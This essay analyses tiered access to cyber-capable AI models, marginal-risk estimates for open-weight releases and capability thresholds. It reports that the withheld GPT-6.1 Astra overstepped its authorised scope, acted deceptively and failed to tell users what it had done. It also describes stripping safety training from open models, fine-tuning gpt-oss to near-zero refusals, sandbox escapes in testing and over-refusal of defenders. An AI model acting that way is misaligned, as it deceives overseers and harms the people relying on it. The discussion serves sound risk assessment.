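OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, the company announced an expansion meant to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had signed up, eight of them large American financial companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. By November, OpenAI counted "thousands" of security professionals in the programme, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

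In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the aim is to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI on a large scale. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking repairs, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research on flaws, and only organisations can apply. By the end of November, the tiers worked as follows:

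| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
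| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A customer's access can change even if her tier stays the same. A Blue user who moves from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol loses the looser safeguards. OpenAI also changes the rules for existing models. In mid-November, Blue users had standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra everywhere, but by the end of the month those in organisations with Red approval could get fewer refusals. These changes are an example of continuing adjustment, though customers may find them hard to plan around.

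OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use. All four now have published fixes. It also reports that Poland's cyberattack response team used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. After MikroTik released fixes, the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Stopping real attacks is better evidence of a benefit than a count of flaws, but the researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems, so the benefit is only partly due to the model.

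OpenAI concedes in its application form that its checks will not prevent all misuse. Misuse is also harder to count than repaired flaws, because defenders have good reason to report what they find, while an attacker who has passed the vetting will try to look like a defender. Companies could publish how many approved accounts they suspend and why, though this would cover only the misuse they had detected.

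### How good does the screening have to be?

Suppose 100,000 people apply for an access tier and 100 of them are malicious. A check that passes 95% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones would admit 94,905 honest people and 5 malicious ones. It would refuse 4,995 honest people and 95 malicious ones.

The check correctly classifies 95% of honest applicants and 95% of malicious ones, but about 98% of the people it refuses are honest because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that someone is dangerous. The check also admits five malicious users among nearly 95,000 people, and whether that is few enough depends on what each of them could do.

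Suppose access is worth $1,000 to each honest user, and the developer could also use a strict check that passes 60% of honest applicants and 1% of malicious ones. That check admits 59,940 honest people and one malicious person. The table gives the total value of each policy in millions of dollars, ignoring the cost of the checks.

| Harm from each malicious user | Admit everyone | Ordinary check | Strict check |
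|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | **98.9** | 94.9 | 59.9 |
| $1 million | −0.1 | **89.9** | 58.9 |
| $20 million | −1,900.1 | −5.1 | **39.9** |
| $100 million | −9,900.1 | −405.1 | −40.1 |

If a malicious user could cause only $10,000 of harm, the ordinary check costs more in lost benefits than it prevents in harm. It becomes worthwhile at about $53,000. The strict check keeps out four more malicious users but turns away 34,965 more honest people, at a cost of about $35 million, so it is better only when each malicious user could cause more than $8.7 million of harm. Above roughly $60 million, the developer should admit nobody from this group unless it can improve the check or limit what users can do.

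Averages can be misleading when one misuse would be catastrophic. Assuming independent decisions, the ordinary check has a 99.4% chance of admitting at least one of the 100 malicious applicants. Even a check that passed only one malicious applicant in 1,000 would have a 9.5% chance of admitting at least one of the 100. No realistic amount of vetting would make it safe to offer thousands of people a tool that any one of them could use to cause a disaster.

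The figures also change if refused applicants can try again, which Anthropic allows after seven days. If everyone refused in the example gets a second, independent check, the number of honest people refused falls from 4,995 to about 250, while the number of malicious people admitted rises from 5 to almost 10. In reality the two decisions would not be independent, since a company can look at the earlier application and ask for something new.

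The developer can also combine the check with monitoring. If monitoring stops four out of five malicious users before they do any harm, only one succeeds under the ordinary check, and the developer does not have to refuse another 35,000 honest people.

### Large and American organisations first

Access tiers tend to favour large, well-connected organisations. Certificates, background checks and controlled devices are routine at a bank but expensive for a company of four people. American organisations may also find it easier to get access. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean forum post, says that only some verified US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 before October. The US government's part in reviewing Anthropic's highest tier may also discourage foreign applicants.

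Starting with large firms is reasonable because so many people use their software. Developers have since widened access. Anthropic said the June expansion of Glasswing covered organisations in the US and overseas, and OpenAI has provided its cyber models to NATO and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Individuals can join the lowest tier at both companies.

Both companies also offer financial help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. This funding helps a water utility that would qualify for access but cannot pay, though it does little for a competent researcher who lacks the right documents or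 lives in a country that an American company is unwilling to serve.

Organisations that do not qualify for access can still benefit through firms that do. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme in which approved partners build the models into their security products and services. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude to do security work for customers, who receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. A small hospital could get much of the protection this way without running the model or keeping an account secure. But it would depend on a security firm's prices and interest in small customers.

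### Stolen and shared accounts

Even perfect vetting would not stop an attacker who steals an approved user's account, so much of what the companies require of applicants concerns the applicants' own security. OpenAI's individual users need a physical security key and can no longer sign in with a password. Anthropic requires organisations in all tiers to replace API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer permit long-lived keys.

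Limits on the number of users also help. Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers take over one account in 1,000 each year. An organisation with 25 approved accounts then has a 2.5% chance of losing at least one, compared with 92% for an organisation with 2,500. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's API exceeds the limit for its tier, all of its workspaces lose access to the programme until it is back within the limit.

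Sharing is harder to prevent by technical means, because an employee can run a request for a friend. OpenAI's contract forbids customers to share or sell access without its written consent. Customers must also report any suspected misuse immediately and compensate OpenAI for claims that arise from a violation. These terms give an established company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but they will hardly deter a criminal who signed up with a false identity.

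### Defenders who still get refused

Many legitimate researchers still meet the unnecessary refusals that tiers are supposed to spare them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models had been refusing defenders' requests at high rates. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

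The companies can reply that approval is often quick. A researcher writing on AppSec Santa (2026) reports being blocked by Claude in the morning and getting approval that afternoon. One person's experience does not show how long most applicants wait, but it is consistent with Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a higher one.

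The reply is less convincing for Red Team Access, where high demand had pushed reviews beyond two weeks by early December. A team in the middle of a cyber attack cannot wait that long, so an organisation that may need the tier should apply in advance. Both companies say their safeguards may still block permitted work even after approval, and both tell customers to check whether their administrator has turned the access on.

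### Critics who need permission

A researcher who wants to study how a company's looser safeguards fail needs that company's permission to use the model under them. The company may be reluctant to give a critic access, and a critic who has access may soften her conclusions to avoid losing it, as testers may in a staged release. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to withdraw access at their discretion. Anthropic lets refused applicants apply again, but it also judges the second application.

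Detailed public criteria make an unfair refusal easier to recognise, and Anthropic publishes fairly detailed ones. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and UK governments' AI institutes to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. This provides some independent scrutiny, but the institutes study what concerns governments, so they cannot replace academics and journalists who choose their own questions. A neutral board, like the one proposed for staged releases, could hear appeals from researchers a company has refused, or control a small share of the places itself.

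### Letting regulators run the tiers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators decide on access instead of developers. Regulators would sort AI systems into three tiers, named after the systems' uses, and set the conditions for using each.

| Tier | Systems | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Small models with deliberately limited abilities | Anonymous use; open weights |
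| AI for Exploration | Capable models for research and business | Identified users and recorded use, with stricter conditions for more capable models |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable models | Vetted organisations and purposes; full records; no public weights |

The regulator would consider a system's capability, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. It would then assign the system to the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. For example, a mathematics tutor built on a leading model would count as frontier AI. Despite the tiers' names, a system's abilities would often matter more than its purpose.

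An independent body would have less reason to exclude a company's critics, and researchers might be able to apply once instead of applying to each developer. But the proposal could restrict far more people than the companies' tiers do. Anyone who pays can now use Claude Opus 5.5 for essays or programming, and Anthropic vets only those who want the looser cyber safeguards. If regulators put such a model in the frontier tier, they would presumably reserve it for vetted organisations. Toh and Jain accept that tiers would not eliminate misuse. A regulator would face the same trade-off as the companies between refusing honest people and admitting malicious ones.

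The proposal rests partly on research on open-weight models. In one case, researchers spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. This is a good reason to be careful about publishing the weights of dangerous models, but it is not evidence that regulators would sort systems or vet users better than developers do. A regulator could test its vetting on a small scale by reviewing a sample of past applications to the cyber programmes without seeing the companies' decisions. It could then compare how many of the users it would have admitted, and how many of those the companies admitted, later broke the rules.

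## How is the added risk of wider access weighed against its benefit?

A developer that uses access tiers can turn away customers it does not trust, but publishing a model's weights gives hospitals, students and criminals the same access. Before publishing, the developer must judge whether the good people do with the model will outweigh the harm. The usual approach is to ask what the release would add. A new model does not add to the danger from criminals if it helps them no more than a search engine or an older model they can already use.

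Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that decision-makers should judge the risks of openness in terms of marginal risk.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk in six steps. One case they worked through was using open-weight models to find software flaws automatically.

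1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states would use a model to search software for flaws they could exploit.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks. They also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to guard against all of them.
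3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations protect their systems in layers, run the same search tools themselves, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. A closed model is easier to monitor, but its developer would struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
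5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders could use language models to improve their fuzzers and analyse malicious software, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

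Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They followed the same steps for sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite conclusion. People could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop, there were already victims, and good defences were hard to find. A developer therefore needs to estimate the marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse.

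The cybersecurity estimate also shows why the sixth step matters. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop attacks on the Linux kernel. Although the model is closed, its abilities make it much harder to assume that the balance between attack and defence will stay the same. Anyone citing the 2024 conclusion for a new open model would have to repeat the analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not claim that the studies were wrong.

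### Added to what?

An estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what the release is compared with. In an invented example, 100 amateurs attempt a harmful task, and 15 would succeed with a new open-weight model. The other numbers in the example are how many would succeed without it.

| Baseline | Successes with the baseline | Successes added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
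| Web search | 5 | 10 |
| A closed model with safeguards | 9 | 6 |
| The best existing open model | 12 | 3 |

All three comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions. The comparison with web search shows how much AI has helped the amateurs in total. To decide whether to publish the weights, the developer needs to know what the amateurs would do otherwise. They would use the best other tool they could get, so the release adds three successes. If the developer is choosing between publishing the weights and offering the same model through an API, it should instead compare the risks of those two options.

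A closed model is a fair baseline only if the developer counts what attackers can actually get from it. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people get around their safeguards. If those safeguards improve, fewer amateurs succeed with the closed model, so the added risk of the open model grows even though the open model has not changed.

The results of comparing language models with web search have changed considerably since 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from that year in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices who could use several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately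 as those who had only internet search. The trial is strong evidence that models now help novices answer such questions, but weaker evidence that they help novices carry out attacks, which also require laboratory work. It also does not show what open weights add, because the models Zhang names were closed.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests cover only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. Before the release, they therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be more dangerous and tested the result.

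OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of general ability. It then trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity to make it as capable as possible. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. It did not publish the altered models.

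Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version, which almost never refused those tasks.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
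|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the best, but sometimes by very little |
| Four biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | No comparison |

The extra cybersecurity training made little difference. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

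OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for a model that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of existing open models, without substantially advancing the frontier. They say the findings "contributed to" OpenAI's decision to release the model. The company's full assessment also considered how attacks might happen and which safeguards were available.

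Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so the tests may have understated what an attacker could get from those rivals and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The tests may also have understated what a determined attacker could get from gpt-oss, because the team had little training data for some skills and used fairly simple tools. OpenAI was assessing its own product, although SecureBio's part in the tests provided some outside evidence.

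The study also tested one safeguard. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents filtering more favourably, citing research in which safeguards based on removing harmful material before training resisted later tampering ten times better than defences added afterwards. Halving a dataset may still leave enough for the model to learn from.

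### How far behind are open models now?

The open models in OpenAI's comparison are more than a year old, so a developer that used them as a baseline today would overestimate its own model's marginal risk. The research institute Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

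The gap between open-weight models and the frontier seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a figure of six to seven months for October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open model.

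These averages hide some large differences. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another open model, and found that it was far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks and that its safeguards did not block those tasks. The newsletter Interconnects says that another popular index is probably not a good guide to the true frontier, but that open models are likely to stay close behind in programming.

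If open models trail closed ones by six months, withholding a model's weights probably delays wide access to its abilities by about that long. Suppose public access to those abilities would lead to four serious incidents a year. Publishing the weights now, instead of waiting for another developer's open model, would then add two incidents and bring the benefits six months earlier. This reasoning depends on the other developer publishing anyway. If each developer publishes because it expects the others to, all of them may release models that none would have released alone.

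An open model can add significant risk even if it is less capable than the best closed models. In 2025, anyone willing to pay could use o3, so it was a reasonable baseline for what attackers already had. Today, only approved users can get GPT-6 Cyber or Claude Mythos, so an open model somewhat weaker than these could be the best tool available to an attacker who would fail the vetting.

### When small increases add up

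The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises an objection to relying on marginal risk. Each release may add an acceptably small amount of risk, but a series of releases can add a great deal.

Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year, and each new open model raises the existing risk by 5%. After fifteen releases, the risk has more than doubled to about 2.08% (1% × 1.05¹⁵), though each developer could truthfully say that its own model raised the risk by only 5%. Each increase becomes part of the baseline for the next release, so the fifteenth release adds almost twice as much risk as the first (0.099 percentage points instead of 0.05).

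Imprecise tests make gradual increases harder to notice. Wallace and colleagues report that the margins of error on some of their tests were several percentage points wide. If a test cannot detect differences smaller than five points, and each new model scores three points higher than the last, every comparison with the previous model will find no clear difference, but the tenth successor will score 30 points above the original. A developer could catch this by also comparing each new model with the same earlier model.

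Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. If the limit in the example were 1.5% a year, the first eight releases would raise the risk to 1.48%, and the ninth would exceed the limit at 1.55%. The harm people suffer depends on the total risk, and the earlier developers have used up most of what the limit allows, though the ninth might complain that its model is no worse than theirs.

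Even with an absolute limit on total risk, it is still necessary to compare the risk with and without the release. If the total is already above the limit, blocking a model that adds no risk will not lower the total, and people lose the model's benefits. A sensible rule would block a release only if it adds risk and the total would be above the limit.

The main reply to the objection is that society can get better at defending itself. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and organisations can prepare to respond to cyberattacks. The table shows the annual risk in the example if defences improve after every release.

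| Number of releases | No new defences | Defences cut risk by 2% each time | Defences cut risk by 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28% | 1.15% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 1.63% | 1.33% | 0.98% |
| 15 | 2.08% | 1.54% | 0.96% |
| 30 | 4.32% | 2.36% | 0.93% |

Defences have to remove about 4.8% of the risk after each release to keep it at 1%. It is uncertain whether they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that defenders also have less time to prepare when open models follow closed ones more quickly.

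A developer should credit its release only with defences that people could not have built, or would have built later, without the open model. If DNA companies would have introduced screening anyway, for example, the screening lowers the risk with or without the new model. It may make the total risk acceptable, but it is not a benefit of publishing the weights.

### Measuring the benefits

Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would not settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps do not show how to weigh risk against benefit and do not include what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. They also call the economic benefits of open models "largely undocumented".

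People have often taken those benefits for granted because openness has worked well before. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) judged that the benefits had clearly outweighed the risks in the past, but doubted this would hold for highly capable models. The table lists some ways to measure the benefits of a particular release.

| Benefit | Possible measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
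| Research | Useful studies that needed this model's weights | Some studies also need the training data, which developers often keep private |
| Defence | Flaws that defenders repaired sooner because of the model | Defenders may have found the same flaws with other tools |
| Competition | Prices and the number of suppliers before and after the release | Customers may choose a model for its quality, whether or not it is open |
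| Privacy | Work done with data that an organisation may not send to another company | The organisation may already have had a suitable open model |
| Wider distribution | Improvements for people whom closed models serve badly | Downloads do not show who uses a model or how much it helps them |

Defence is probably the hardest of these benefits to judge, because the same release helps attackers. Defenders can run an open model on confidential code, but Zhang doubts that such advantages will be enough. This is partly because existing AI tools are too unreliable for defenders to trust them fully with important systems. A count of repaired flaws is therefore useful only alongside an estimate of the attacks the model made possible.

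Competition can also improve in one market but not another. Free weights may help a small company sell a medical transcription service, but the company still has to buy or rent chips from a few large suppliers. Interconnects argues that costs fall enormously once a freely licensed model can do a task. An economist could test this by tracking the price of a fixed task, such as transcribing an hour of speech, before and after a suitable open model appears.

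Researchers should measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. Suppose 1,000 clinics use a new open model to write up patient notes, and each saves five hours a week, for a total of 5,000 hours. If 900 of them would otherwise have used an older open model that saved four hours, and the other 100 would have used no model, the new model adds only 900 × 1 + 100 × 5 = 1,400 hours a week. A developer that says its model adds little risk because similar models exist cannot also count all 5,000 hours as a benefit.

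The cost of training a model is a poor measure of the benefit of releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. If 1,000 organisations downloaded them, the total saving would not be $6 billion, because hardly any of them would otherwise have trained their own model. The benefit to each organisation is the difference between using Llama 2 and using its next-best option.

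Benefits are seldom measured this carefully, partly because the developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. They are also spread among many people, and some, such as a scientific discovery, may take years to appear. Companies' safety policies call for tests of dangerous abilities, but those tests do not measure what a hospital would gain from wider access. Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to invest in measuring the effects of openness, and mention that the UK's regulator had begun such work.

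Releasing a model in stages could provide some of the missing evidence, because it would help researchers separate the benefit of open weights from the benefit of the model itself. If the developer offers the model through an API for several months before publishing the weights, researchers can study what users can do only after the weights are published. For example, they could survey hospitals that are barred from sending patient data to the API and find out how many start using the model once they can run it themselves.

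### Two proposals for open-weight releases

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), published in November 2026 by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, sets out a procedure for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Developers are asked to consider where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it could do after harmful retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. The risk is unacceptable when the danger from the first three together exceeds what society can absorb. A developer should set a lower capability limit for an open model than for a closed one, because it cannot control the open model after release.

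Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone has tampered with the model. A yellow-zone model needs a staged or restricted release, and a developer should suspend the release of a red-zone model. They cite Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. Z.ai first had approved security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

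The procedure addresses several weaknesses of a simple marginal comparison by calling for tests of the worst version an attacker could make, as in the gpt-oss study, and for regular reviews of whether capability has built up over successive releases. However, it leaves the choice of zone to "holistic judgment", so two developers could reach different decisions from the same evidence. Published weights are also available in every country, but societies differ in their ability to absorb harm, so a model that is safe enough for a country with excellent cyber defences may not be safe enough for one with weaker defences.

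Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones. That would save small developers a lot of unnecessary work, but it could be a mistake when only vetted users can use those closed models. Developers should compare an open model with what unvetted attackers can use, as well as with the best closed model.

Zhang addresses a narrower problem: developers often do not say whom they are worried about. He proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. Developers would write this description before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. They would then find it harder to choose an attacker who makes the results look better.

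The same test result can mean a serious risk from one attacker and very little from another. In their gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on their professional-level security challenges. A well-funded group searching public code on its own machines might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside another organisation's network probably could not.

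Zhang compared how the safety policies of twelve developers described potential attackers as of April 2026, and found large differences. Magic's policy described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Other policies used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for the weapons and cyber risks Zhang studied. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

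A developer that profiles a single attacker can still miss how attackers help one another. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered model for people who could never have done it themselves. A developer using Zhang's six attributes should therefore describe both the team and the novice who downloads the altered model. Otherwise the developer might conclude that the novice lacks the skill and the team lacks the motive, and miss the danger they pose together.

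Zhang leaves others to decide what risk is acceptable and what the release policy should be, so his proposal could supply part of the evidence for Tse and colleagues' zones. Neither proposal explains how much benefit would justify a given risk. Tse and colleagues describe the benefits of openness at length and tell developers to weigh them, but their zones depend only on risk. A yellow-zone model that could greatly improve medical care in poor countries would face the same restrictions as one that duplicates an existing product.

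## Do fixed capability limits settle who gets access?

Weighing risk against benefit takes evidence that developers rarely have, and a company eager to launch can usually find a calculation that supports launching. A capability threshold is a simpler rule. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and adds safeguards or restricts access if the model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such thresholds in the policies of twelve developers.

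### From a described ability to a restriction

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then describes abilities that would make such harm more likely, with two levels for cybersecurity. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
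|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them | Have strong safeguards against misuse before outside release, and security controls during development |
| Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, then apply them during development as well as at release |

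To find out whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI can then order slower studies, such as tests by outside experts.

OpenAI does not rely on a good score alone. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, considers all the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Top management can accept or reject the group's advice.

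### What crossing a threshold means for access

OpenAI's framework does not specify which people may use a model that has crossed a threshold. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it allows several kinds. The model can refuse dangerous requests, monitoring can catch people who misuse it, or OpenAI can give access only to people it trusts. A company could therefore meet the same requirement by offering everyone a model that refuses or by offering a few vetted customers one that does not.

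Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also identifies levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the release is safe enough. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so access may begin to narrow before then.

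Anthropic used to tie access more directly to thresholds. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) took effect on 8 July and is organised around a roadmap for safety work and regular Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review. The safety levels that used to determine the required safeguards now appear in an appendix. Access therefore seems to depend more on Anthropic's overall account of the risk than on whether the model has passed a threshold.

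### GPT-6 Astra crosses the line

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

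OpenAI took precautions before it had proof that they were needed. This was sensible, because a few weeks of unnecessary precautions would do much less harm than letting a dangerous model escape its test environment.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

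Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public despite its Critical rating, though the rating affected what each group could do with the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

| Group | Access planned for launch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | The model with its refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk | The same, but the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests |
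| A small group of testers | Advanced cybersecurity work |
| Daybreak Blue customers | Advanced cybersecurity work at a later date |

OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted, and it planned to keep adjusting them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work. OpenAI later changed Daybreak Blue customers' access to Astra, although the model's rating stayed the same.

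GPT-6 Cyber shows even more clearly that the threshold didn't determine who could use a model. OpenAI rated it Critical too, but CNA reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at launch. OpenAI relied mainly on vetting to make GPT-6 Cyber safe to release to specialists, whereas it relied mainly on refusals and monitoring to make Astra safe to release to the public.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on development. The framework says to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions. OpenAI could argue that it did not classify Astra as Critical until September, when the new safeguards were ready. But that argument depends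 on the date of the classification, which OpenAI chose.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra against the 2025 wording.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails for a different reason

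OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra update in September because of how the model behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that it fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what it had done (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Rai (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that it was more deceptive than its predecessor (*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

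The model had improved in one respect. It was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. A user who asks a model to repair a program wants it to keep trying after the first error, but not to use a colleague's password when it lacks permission to open a file.

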